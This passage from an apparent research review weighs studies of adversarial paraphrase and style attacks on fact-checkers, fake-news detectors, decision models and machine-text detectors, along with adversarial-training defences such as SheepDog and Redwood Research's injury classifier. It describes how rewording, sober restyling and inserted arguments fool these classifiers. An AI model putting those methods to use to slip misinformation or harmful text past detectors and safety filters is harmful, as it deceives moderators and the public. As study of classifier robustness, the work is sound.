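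ClaimBuster's 97.02% overstates the danger because Bethany and colleagues counted it as an error when the system answered that it did not have enough information. ClaimBuster often gave that answer because its word matching found nothing relevant to the reworded claim. Failing to find a fact-check is a fault, but it does less harm than declaring a false claim true.

The successful rewrites were 28–54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, though simplifying claims before checking them removed part of the problem. They also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". This raises doubts about their validity, because "the senator took the money" can be false while "the senator reportedly took the money" is true. The check by GPT-4o should catch such changes, but no person read the successful rewrites, and the human ratings used to set the similarity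 limits covered other pairs. The share of valid rewrites is therefore unknown.

The success rates also combine two tasks, making false claims look true and making true claims look false. In the lie-detector experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was very good at making lies look true but almost useless at the reverse. Their analysis suggests that it made the same generic changes whatever the goal, and that these changes happen to signal truth. If GPT-4o does the same, it had the easier task most of the time, because most of the PolitiFact claims were false.

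### Why the older attacks did so badly

The gap between 3.90% and 40.34% does not prove that whole-sentence rewriting beats small edits, because the comparison is uneven. TextFooler and the other three older attacks need probabilities, but the fact-checking systems return only verdicts, so Bethany and colleagues ran these attacks on a substitute, a RoBERTa classifier they had fine-tuned on an earlier set of political statements. There is no particular reason to expect an edit that fools RoBERTa to fool a system that looks up evidence.

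The older attacks also had only ten queries each. The claims average 103 characters, or perhaps 17 words, so TextFooler would have run out of queries before it finished ranking the words.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unevenness, but argue that the rewriting agent's results without the second agent show that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences. That doesn't follow, because the rewriting agent also queried the real system directly. A better test would use a word-substitution attack that needs only labels. The paper cites several, though they might not achieve much in ten queries either. The results show that an attacker with few queries and no probabilities does much better with a language model than with the older tools, but not that fact-checkers can withstand synonyms and typos.

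There is also no comparison with resubmitting the unaltered claims. Language models and live searches can give different answers to the same question. If a system wrongly changed its verdict on 2% of repeated queries, an attack allowed ten tries would appear to succeed 18% of the time without any rewriting (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The older attacks had near-zero success against Sonar, which suggests that its verdicts were more stable than that, but resubmitting the unaltered claims would measure this directly.

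### A model that only makes decisions

Two recent benchmarks make that measurement and test small edits fairly. Both test Jev, a typed decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. The user of a typed decision model supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating any text (Tang and Zheng, *Typed Decision Models*, 2026). An online shop could use one to sort complaints into queues. Unlike a fine-tuned BERT, the model accepts new categories with every request.

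TypeSafe says Jev is "neither small nor an LLM" and keeps its design secret. But many of the open models that imitate it are language models with an added step that reads off the probabilities of the allowed answers. An attacker can use those probabilities to guide a search for rewordings that change the model's answer.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 862 questions, from customer support to content moderation. They attacked only the questions it answered correctly. For paraphrases, a language model reworded part of the text, and a search kept developing the versions that most reduced Jev's confidence in the right answer. They also tried synonyms and character edits. An attack counted only if Jev was wrong on at least two of three repeats. Without edits, Jev was wrong 0.17% of the time.

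Language models then reviewed the edits and removed those that seemed to change the correct answer:

| Edit | Query limit | Edits kept by the review | Success before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence paraphrase | 64 | 93% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 69% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Characters | 1,024 | 73% | 41.2% | 24.1% |

Paraphrases and synonyms were equally effective within the margin of error. Character edits were more effective, but they had 16 times as many queries as paraphrases, and a typical success took 578 queries. On 52 successful attacks, another language model agreed with the first stage of the review 75% of the time, barely more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.14). A stricter second stage reached a kappa of 0.41.

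### Ordinary paraphrases against typos

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of Jev with a wider range of attacks. In their simplest test, a language model wrote four ordinary paraphrases without feedback from Jev. They also used SCPN, the 2018 paraphraser, and several word and character attacks. An edit passed their check only if two other language models both answered the altered question correctly.

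They ran all the attacks on four datasets: film reviews from SST-2, exam-style questions, spam messages and attempts to smuggle instructions into a prompt. Combining their results gives these rates for 488 questions that Jev originally answered correctly:

| Attack | Average queries | Jev wrong | Wrong, and edit passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary paraphrases | 4 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| SCPN | 11 | 13.7% | 1.0% |
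| DeepWordBug (characters) | 115 | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| TextFooler (words) | 329 | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| SememePSO (words) | 2,027 | 62.9% | 16.2% |
| Charmer (characters) | 5,756 | 92.2% | 44.1% |

Jev also got 1.0% of the unaltered questions wrong at least once in eight repeats. Ordinary paraphrases that pass the check are therefore no more likely to cause an error than asking the same question again. SCPN succeeded much less often than in 2021, when it fooled BERT on 52.84% of SST-2 sentences. Here it fooled Jev on 12.2% of the 98 SST-2 questions, and only one of the 98 had a successful rewrite that passed the check. SCPN had fewer tries than in 2021, but that can't explain much of the difference.

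The check is strict because it rejects any valid edit that also misleads one of the checking models. The true success rates probably lie between those in the last two columns, or between 8.6% and 49.8% for TextFooler.

The two benchmarks' results for paraphrases seem to conflict, with success rates of 8.0% and 0.8%. Most of the difference probably comes from the search for edits. When Hu and colleagues tried only the first edit their method proposed, the three kinds of rewording together succeeded just 0.8% of the time. The benchmarks also use different questions and different checks. Their results for character edits differ too, but Charmer's 44.1% took several times as many queries as Hu and colleagues allowed. Lan and colleagues describe Hu and colleagues' benchmark as testing fixed edits with a single query each, presumably referring to an earlier version, since the current one includes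 a search.

Both agree that small spelling edits do more damage than paraphrases if the attacker can make enough queries. Even random typos can lower accuracy. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a small decision model's accuracy at identifying topics fell from 92.8% to 77.4% when 15% of the characters were changed, while a simple statistical baseline lost less than one percentage point. Language models process text in familiar chunks of letters, and a typo can break a common word into chunks that rarely occur together. A paraphrase avoids this problem because it uses normal words. But typos are easy for a person to spot and for a spellchecker to correct.

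### Do the rewrites fool newer models?

Paraphrases that fooled Jev worked about as well on other models, whereas character edits worked much less often. Lan and colleagues took the edits that had passed their check and tried them on five more decision models. The success rate of Charmer, which edits characters, fell from 93.1% on Jev to between 12.9% and 28.2% on the others. The success rate of SCPN, which paraphrases, was 5.4% on Jev and between 4.7% and 12.5% on the others. Hu and colleagues' paraphrases similarly fooled Jev on 8.0% of questions and eight open models on 5.3–13.6%.

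A character search finds quirks of one model. The few paraphrases that work seem to produce questions that are hard for all models, or questions whose correct answer has changed without the reviewers noticing. A changed answer would make the attack transfer between models, as it did with the softened hate speech.

Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on 141 human-reviewed edits, chosen because they tended to fool several models at once. Most of the 30 models were not used to select the edits. OpenAI's decision service fell from 91.4% accuracy to 77.9%, and a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity fell from 94.3% to 75.9%. These results show that models from late 2026 still make mistakes on altered questions that people consider fair. They don't show how often rewording would fool either model, because the set mixes paraphrases with word and character edits and the selection favours difficult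 cases.

Attacks are much easier when the attacker may add text. When Hu and colleagues inserted a bad argument for a wrong answer, without any command to obey it, Jev changed its decision on 77.2% of questions. Many attacks presented as paraphrasing may work partly by adding text. The spam message that became a note about a subscription, for example, gained a billing change, a start date and a polite request to get in touch, all of which make it look more legitimate.

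## What happens when style is itself a clue to the label?

StyleAdv assumes that a text's style has no bearing on its correct label. This is only partly true for fake news. Rewriting a false article in sober prose does not make it true, but sober articles are true more often than sensational ones, so a classifier can score well by using an article's style rather than its claims.

Suppose a training set of 1,000 invented articles looks like this:

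| | Sober | Sensational |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 100 | 400 |

A classifier that calls every sober article true and every sensational one false gets 850 of 1,000 articles right, or 85%. If someone rewrites all the false articles in a sober style, its accuracy drops to 45%. If they also rewrite all the true ones in a sensational style, it drops to zero.

A classifier that uses content as well as style can still fail. In this table, a sober article is 4.5 times as likely to be true as false. Suppose a false article's claims, taken alone, make it three times as likely to be false as true. If the two clues are independent, the classifier will calculate odds of 4.5 to 3 that a sober rewrite of that article is true, and so mislabel it. Relying on style is reasonable for a program that can't look anything up, as long as nobody changes the style on purpose.

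A classifier that has learned to judge text by its style has little else to rely on. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested misinformation detectors on plain statements of fact, some with a wrong answer swapped in, along the lines of "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". Detectors that did well on ordinary misinformation datasets were only slightly better than guessing on these statements.

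They also measured what happens when style and label go together in training and the pairing then reverses. Llama 3 8B rewrote texts from 16 datasets to be positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in vocabulary. In training, each style went with one label, and in the test it went with the other. These are the average accuracies:

| Detector | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Formality reversed | Vocabulary reversed |
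|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, prompted only | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

Changes in content can't explain drops in accuracy this large, since human annotators found that about 91% of the rewrites they checked were still as true or false as before. The detectors had learned the style, and training on the sentiment version made DeBERTa better at telling positive from negative film reviews, although it hadn't been trained for that task. When Llama rewrote text to imitate young or old authors, people could hardly tell the two styles apart, and the detectors' accuracy fell by only a few points, presumably because there was no clear style to learn.

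The prompted Llama lost little because it had never trained on the misleading pairing of style and label, but it was not much better than guessing to begin with. The experiment is also deliberately extreme, since style is a weaker guide to the label in real training data.

### False news in a sober voice

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) attacked detectors trained on real-world news collections. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite false articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and true ones in the style of a tabloid, the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Unlike StyleAdv, this attack used only one rewrite per article in each test and did not select the rewrites that fooled the detector.

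The articles came from three datasets, each half true and half false. PolitiFact has 450 political articles and GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities. LUN has 7,500 articles, and its false ones are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table shows F1, averaged over the two labels, before and after the attack that used CNN and the *National Enquirer*. Random guessing scores about 50, and giving every article the same label scores 33.

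| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| KPT, another fine-tuned model | 87.7 → 74.4 | 74.2 → 71.6 | 84.1 → 52.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted only | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The paper highlights a fall in F1 of up to 38%, which is LLaMA2's loss of 38.3 points on LUN. Among the ten detectors trained for the task, KPT lost the most, at 31.8 points. None of the ten lost more than 6 points on GossipCop.

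Wu and colleagues attribute the large performance losses on LUN to its false articles, since satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a recognisable style. Detectors trained on LUN would then rely more on style, and their performance would drop more when it changes.

Paraphrasing without a target style does much less damage. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, used three language models to paraphrase true and false news about COVID-19. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 to between 87.7 and 92.2, depending on the paraphraser. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the damage on LUN came from the change of style.

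It is less certain that the false articles stayed false after rewriting. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether originals and rewrites supported each other's central claims, and 86–89% passed. But the rewrites they checked were ones made for training, in an "objective and professional" tone, not the ones used in the attack. In the example they print, a false article's headline says that the police "BUSTED" a president's daughter, while the sober rewrite says that her "Recent Activities Raise Concerns". The new headline drops the false claim, so a detector could reasonably rate it as more believable.

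### SheepDog

Wu and colleagues also built SheepDog, a detector meant to ignore style. It is a RoBERTa classifier with three additions to its training:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article in four tones. Two are typical of reliable sources ("objective and professional" and "neutral") and two of unreliable ones ("emotionally triggering" and "sensational"). Training uses the original with one rewrite of each type, chosen at random.
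2. A penalty applies whenever the classifier's probabilities for a rewrite differ from those for the original.
3. For each false article, GPT-3.5 picks out its faults from a list of four, such as a lack of credible sources or a biased opinion. The classifier learns to predict these faults as well as the label.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the ordinary classification error on the original article. L_style is the penalty from the second step, averaged over the two rewrites, and L_attr is the error in predicting the faults.

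The invented table shows why the rewrites help. Adding a sober and a sensational copy of every article gives 950 true and 600 false articles in sober style, and 550 true and 900 false in sensational style. The rule "sober means true" now gets 1,850 of 3,000 right, or 62%, down from 85%, so the classifier has to find a better clue in the content.

On restyled LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6 and an ordinary RoBERTa scored 52.5. Almost all of the gain came from the rewrites, since SheepDog scored 53.3 without them and 84.8 without the list of faults. Its accuracy did not drop on unaltered articles, and on LUN it beat the best rival by 9 points.

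GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attack, but SheepDog's robustness seems to depend only a little on having learned GPT-3.5's version of each style. SheepDog still scored 81.9 on LUN when LLaMA2 wrote the training rewrites. The choice of tone mattered more. With "emotionally triggering" as the only unreliable tone, the score fell to about 77, but with "sensational" alone it stayed at about 86.

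### Changing the mood

If SheepDog's protection depends on the tones it was trained on, it might fail on other tones. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express one of four emotions. On PolitiFact, SheepDog's F1 fell from 88.7 to 84.2 for anger, 79.6 for sadness, 75.7 for joy and 70.2 for happiness. Joy and happiness are nearly the same instruction, so the gap between them suggests that results from PolitiFact's 90 test articles are imprecise. On GossipCop, with 1,584 test articles, no emotion lowered SheepDog's F1 by more than about 1 point.

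Here true and false articles got the same emotion, which makes tone useless as a clue without turning it against the detector. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tried to turn it against the detector. Earlier research had linked negative sentiment to fake news, so they made true articles negative and false ones positive, with an instruction not to change any facts. These are the F1 scores:

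| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted only | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |

Some of these apparent errors may be correct classifications. A misinformation expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals and found that all ten neutral ones kept the facts but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because quotations had changed. The attack made all the true articles negative, so some of them may also have ended up with altered quotations and no longer been entirely true.

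Tahmasebi and colleagues then gave Llama a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every article. Adding up their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 true and 792 false test articles, shows how often Llama answered "fake":

| Version | True articles called fake | False articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 | 267 |
| Positive | 401 | 438 |
| Negative | 431 | 505 |
| Neutral | 162 | 201 |

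Adding either positive or negative emotion made Llama more likely to label both true and false articles as false, so the earlier assumption about negative sentiment was wrong for this model. Making a false article cheerful raised its chance of being caught. Only the neutral version would help a forger, as it reduced the number of false articles caught by a quarter.

Their detector, AdSent, removes the clue by having a language model rewrite every article neutrally, in both training and use. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then classifies the rewritten article. On neutral versions of the test articles, AdSent scored 87.8 on PolitiFact and 78.3 on GossipCop, while SheepDog scored 83.0 and 39.6. On GossipCop, SheepDog labeled 93% of the neutral versions of true articles fake. This is the opposite of Llama's bias, so a neutral tone does not make every detector more likely to label articles true.

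It is hard to say how much of AdSent's lead comes from neutral rewriting. AdSent uses a Llama model many times larger than SheepDog's RoBERTa, and the comparison doesn't include a Llama fine-tuned on ordinary articles.

AdSent also did better on Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles, with an F1 of 84–88 compared with SheepDog's 80–82. The breakdown by label is more useful for judging the threat from forgers, who would disguise false articles but have little reason to make true ones look like tabloid stories. Restyling raised SheepDog's error rate on false articles from 12% to 15–22%, and on true articles it rose more, from 9% to 18–20%. The combined F1 therefore overstates how much a forger gains against SheepDog. AdSent caught 91–93% of the disguised false articles, compared with 84% of the originals, but it also called about a fifth of the restyled true ones fake.

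### Confidently wrong

A detector can pass a restyled article to a human moderator when its confidence is low, but this safeguard fails when the detector is confident and wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* examines the confidence of three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, none of them trained to detect fake news. Each model read an article and chose answer A or B, one meaning real and the other fake.

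The study uses a technique called the logit lens to follow each answer as it forms. These models process text in 28 or 32 layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers, and after the last layer a final step converts the list into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that final step early, after each layer, to find out what the model would have answered if it had stopped there:

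p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, and "norm" rescales it. W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

On unaltered articles, the model's answer emerges about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The model is briefly overconfident, and the last layers then lower its confidence towards its actual accuracy. The study measures the remaining error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama 3 on LUN, this gap was only 0.016, so when the model was 90% sure, it was right about 90% of the time.

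On Wu and colleagues' restyled articles, the correction in the last layers fails. Llama's average gap on LUN rose to about 0.34. Across the three models, confidence stayed near 95% while accuracy collapsed. This is accuracy on the original articles and under the most damaging of the four combinations of publishers:

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% → 33% | 60% → 33% | 87% → 37% |
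| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% → 32% | 62% → 31% | 89% → 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% → 37% | 59% → 36% | 77% → 40% |

All nine results are significantly worse than guessing. The study does not break down the results by label or settle whether the models' judgments had reversed. But with equal numbers of true and false articles and only two possible answers, accuracy can fall below 50% only if a model calls true articles fake more often than it calls false articles fake. On balance, then, the restyling led the models to the wrong answer, as in the invented table, rather than just confusing them.

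When all articles were rewritten in the same tone, sober rewrites changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by at most 0.10, while sensational and emotional ones increased it by 0.22 to 0.40. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5's sensational rewrites all sound alike, so everything looks fake. Another is that a model told to be sensational may exaggerate, which would make true articles less true. The study also had no control task, such as naming an article's topic. If the models had become equally bad at that, the problem would be their handling of strange text in general rather than their judgment of truth.

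Larger and newer models may depend less on style. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had 50 true celebrity stories rewritten as hard news. If a gossipy style were the reason models label such stories fake, they should have labeled fewer of the rewrites fake. GPT-5.2 labeled 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake, though the difference could be chance, since it consists of seven new errors and two corrections. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled five fake in each version, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either.

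Some models evidently tend to label celebrity news fake for reasons other than style. In a larger sample of true articles, GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. In many of the errors Lai examined, the model's stated reason was that claims about private life can't be verified or that entertainment journalism is unreliable. Lai did not test false stories written in a sober style, which is the kind a forger would write. A system that searches for evidence can depend less on such clues, though rewording can also disrupt its search.

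### When the label is about who wrote the words

Detectors of machine-written text also use style, but for them style is close to what they are supposed to detect, because the label records who wrote the words. A false article is still false after rewording, but when a language model rewords a person's essay, the model has written the new words, so the correct label may change. Whether the result counts as "human" depends on why someone is asking, since a publisher might care who had the ideas and a teacher might care who wrote the sentences.

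Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, separate these cases. Their benchmark includes human originals, machine-written texts, and machine paraphrases of both. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives the higher score to the right text when it compares one from each group, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for RADAR, the best of 11 detectors, when it saw texts in pairs:

| Comparison | AUC |
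|---|---|
| Human text and machine text | 0.910 |
| Human text and machine text that a model paraphrased three times | 0.909 |
| Machine paraphrase of human text and machine paraphrase of machine text | 0.748 |
| Machine text paraphrased once and three times | 0.526 |

Repeated paraphrasing did not change how well RADAR distinguished machine text from human text. This is reassuring only for RADAR, because most of the other detectors performed close to chance even on unparaphrased text.

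Zha and colleagues treat the 0.748 as a failure to detect disguised authorship. But a machine produced the final wording of both texts in that comparison, so a detector that labels both "machine" is arguably right. Telling them apart requires identifying where the ideas came from, which may no longer be possible from the wording.

Even the benchmark's own labels are open to dispute. Its "human" paraphrases come partly from PAWS, whose rewordings are machine-made.

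## Does training on paraphrases make a classifier robust?

The obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on unfamiliar wording is to train it on more wordings. Augmentation means paraphrasing the training texts, giving each paraphrase the label of its source, and training on the originals and the paraphrases together. Adversarial training means attacking the classifier first and then retraining it on the rewrites that fooled it, sometimes for several rounds.

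Either way, some of the copied labels will be wrong. If a paraphrase turns a complaint into praise, it enters the training data marked "negative", and the classifier learns to call praise negative. Adversarial training makes this worse, because it keeps only the rewrites that changed the classifier's output. In the earlier example of one paraphraser attacking two classifiers, the true label changed in 10% of all rewrites, but in two-thirds (90 of 135) of those that changed the better classifier's output. As the classifier improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the rewrites kept in the next round have wrong labels.

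Researchers can pay people to relabel the rewrites or use an automatic filter to discard suspicious ones. The experiments below include both methods, but the earliest experiments either used filters or accepted the noise.

### Training on the paraphrases used in the test

Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the training sentences of their two datasets with SCPN, their syntactic paraphraser, and retrained their LSTMs on the enlarged sets. They did the same with back-translation. An example counts as broken if at least one paraphrase fools the classifier:

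| Paraphrases | Dataset | Broken, before | After | Test accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| SCPN | SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Back-translation | SST | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Back-translation | SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases made the classifiers more robust on both datasets and barely reduced their ordinary accuracy. But the training paraphrases used the same sentence templates as the attack, and the researchers warn that the result shows robustness only to those templates. An attacker who used other templates might succeed as often as before the training.

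They attribute back-translation's failure on SST to its lack of syntactic variety. Label noise could also have contributed, since that combination had the lowest validity of the four (68.1%). The test is also noisy, because it treats the original label as correct for every paraphrase. A classifier would therefore count as more robust if it learned to call a sentence negative even after a paraphrase had made it positive.

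Gan and Ng made two training sets of 25,000 reworded questions, one for each of their tests. They generated the first with the same paraphraser as their 1,062 lightly reworded test questions, but loosened the similarity limit to get more variety. Retraining on this set raised BERT's exact match on the test questions from 79.85% to 80.89%, still below the 83.62% it had scored on the original wording. BERT's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by about a quarter of a point.

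They built the second set to imitate the traps in their 56 hand-written questions. A program found names, dates or places in the passage that had the same type as the right answer, took phrases from the surrounding sentences, and had the paraphraser work those phrases into the question. In this table, the middle columns count correct answers to the 56 trap questions:

| System | Original wording | Reworded, before retraining | After | Ordinary SQuAD questions |
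|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46 | 32 | 39 | 84.0% → 83.3% |
| DrQA | 40 | 22 | 23 | 69.0% → 67.9% |
| BiDAF | 42 | 17 | 22 | 67.7% → 66.2% |

BERT made up half of its loss, rising from 57.14% to 69.64%. That is a gain of seven questions, so luck may explain some of it. If BERT got 11 questions newly right and 4 newly wrong, for example, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. DrQA answered only one more trap question correctly, and its score on ordinary questions fell by more than a point. All three systems still did worse on the trap questions than on the originals, even with training data designed around this trap.

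### Which rewrites are worth training on?

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* compares several sources of rewrites for training, including TPRL, its own paraphraser trained against the classifier. The researchers generated a rewrite of each training text, discarded those with a mutual implication score below 50%, and trained a new classifier from scratch. For SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences, the filter left only 359 TPRL rewrites on average.

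These are the results for the smaller BERT. The last column comes from three annotators, who judged 31 to 36 SST-2 rewrites per attack:

| Rewrites added | Accuracy on that attack's rewrites | Ordinary SST-2 accuracy | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 69.4% → 68.7% | 90.9% → 89.7% | 51.5% |
| StyleAdv | 30.6% → 54.3% | 90.9% → 87.9% | 32.2% |
| Paraphraser not trained against the classifier | 64.4% → 66.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
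| TPRL | 34.8% → 42.3% | 90.9% → 91.2% | 72% |

Ordinary accuracy fell most after training on the rewrites with the fewest valid labels and rose slightly after training on those with the most. This is consistent with wrong labels reducing accuracy, although three attacks are too few to prove it.

Training on paraphrases from a model that was not trained against the classifier made little difference. Across the five classifiers tested, it changed accuracy on similar paraphrases by −0.5 to +1.8 points, while training on TPRL's rewrites raised accuracy on TPRL's attack by 3 to 13 points. Most untargeted paraphrases don't fool the classifier even before retraining, so it has little to learn from them. But even after training on TPRL's rewrites, every classifier still misclassified more than half of the rewrites in TPRL's attack. A harder test would train a new paraphraser against each retrained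 classifier, as a persistent attacker would.

StyleAdv's rewrites produced the largest gains, but some of these are suspect. After training on either SCPN's or StyleAdv's rewrites, the large RoBERTa scored 49.91% on SST-2, down from 93.73%. The dataset is almost evenly split, so a classifier that gave every sentence the same label would score about that. Rewording can't change such a classifier's answers, so RoBERTa's rise from 28.0% to 52.3% on StyleAdv's rewrites may not mean it became more robust. The smaller BERT's gain is more believable because its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by only 3 points.

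### Paying people to relabel the rewrites

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had people label every rewrite. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to know whether adversarial training could make failures extremely rare. Their classifier, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, took three sentences of fan fiction and a machine-written continuation, and predicted whether the continuation described an injury to a character. A filter could use these predictions to block continuations with injuries.

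After training on 166,210 labelled snippets, the classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still passed as safe, which added 12,514 examples.
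3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

Other contractors then labelled the results and judged only 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases injurious, compared with 46% of the contractors' own snippets. GPT-3 softening the injuries could explain some of the difference, but the selection step would also lower the GPT-3 figure, because a decent classifier passes safe snippets more often than injurious ones. If the researchers had marked every paraphrase "injurious", almost four in five labels would have been wrong.

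To check that any improvement came from the adversarial examples and not from having more data, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time. They compared the first classifier with the one that had been through all three rounds:

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
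| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the work needed to fool the classifier, without measurably worsening its performance on ordinary text. Failures took longer to find after each round, including the GPT-3 round. They also seemed milder. Of ten snippets that fooled the first classifier, the worst involved a character who had lost a hand. The worst for the last classifier described a woman in the afterlife seeing her father, which only implies that he had died. One researcher rated the snippets without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

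The experiment could not show whether failures in ordinary text became rarer. The first classifier missed only two injuries, which left almost no room to improve, and 100,033 test snippets were too few to detect a small change. It missed so few mainly because the filter used a strict threshold. The filter blocked anything with an injury score above about 0.2%, including a quarter of harmless continuations. This is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a moderation filter that deleted a quarter of innocent posts would be useless.

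Not all of the remaining failures were mild. When the researchers attacked their own classifiers with the tool, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The doubled times therefore show only how hard the classifier was for those contractors to fool, and a more skilled attacker might need much less time.

### Do paraphrases protect against other attacks?

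A classifier that has learned to ignore wording might also resist typos, word swaps and inserted sentences. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests this on models that score texts instead of labelling them. These models include retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. An attack that edits text succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place or raises a rejected answer's score above that of the preferred one.

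For paraphrase training, a language model reworded every text, and the researchers penalised the squared difference between the classifier's scores for the original and the reworded version. This method doesn't require copying the original's label to the paraphrase, but it still trains the classifier incorrectly when the rewording changes the meaning, because the two texts should then get different scores.

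They compared this with a combination of four other methods: training on random character and word edits, on word swaps chosen with the model's gradients, on small shifts to the vectors that represent words, and on inserted text. The table gives the average number of edits an attack needed, with failed attacks counted as 512:

| Model | Attack | No extra training | Paraphrases | Four methods combined |
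|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Random edits | 122 | 114 | 273 |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 62 | 55 | 151 |
| | Swaps suggested by a language model | 88 | 88 | 116 |
| Reward model | Random edits | 98 | 128 | 276 |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 94 | 118 | 272 |
| | Swaps suggested by a language model | 49 | 61 | 83 |

Paraphrase training helped the reward model somewhat, but it did not help the reranker and barely changed the retriever. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score 21.1% of the time with or without paraphrase training, but only 0.32% of the time after the combined training.

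Average scores on standard benchmarks changed little after the combined training. The reranker's rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Paraphrase training had similar effects, with the reranker scoring 62.3 and the reward model 62.7.

Tamber and colleagues left paraphrasing out of their combination because it had helped so little. But none of their attacks was a paraphrase attack, so we can't judge from their experiment how well either kind of training protects against one. They mention an earlier method, MixAT, that trains chatbots on paraphrased attacks together with shifts to word vectors. The two complemented each other, though ordinary performance often fell somewhat.

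### When the test attack is new

Most of these gains come from tests that resemble the training data. Two detectors from 2026 are useful to compare because only one had trained on the type of attack in its test.

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-written text on 1.55 million examples. They tried adding paraphrases generated by a version of T5, along with a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of a text and its paraphrase more similar, and those of texts from opposite classes less similar. This did not improve their best detector. One likely reason is that about a third of the training data came from RAID, a benchmark that already includes paraphrased machine text, so the extra paraphrases may have added little new information.

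The test set, a hidden part of RAID, contained the same kinds of attack, but paraphrasing still made machine text harder to detect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, the best detector caught 97.0% of unaltered machine texts. None of the eight versions tested caught more than 90.4% of paraphrased ones. Using about six times as much RAID data raised the overall detection rate on RAID by only half a point, while performance on MAGE, another collection of human and machine text, fell by 3.4 points.

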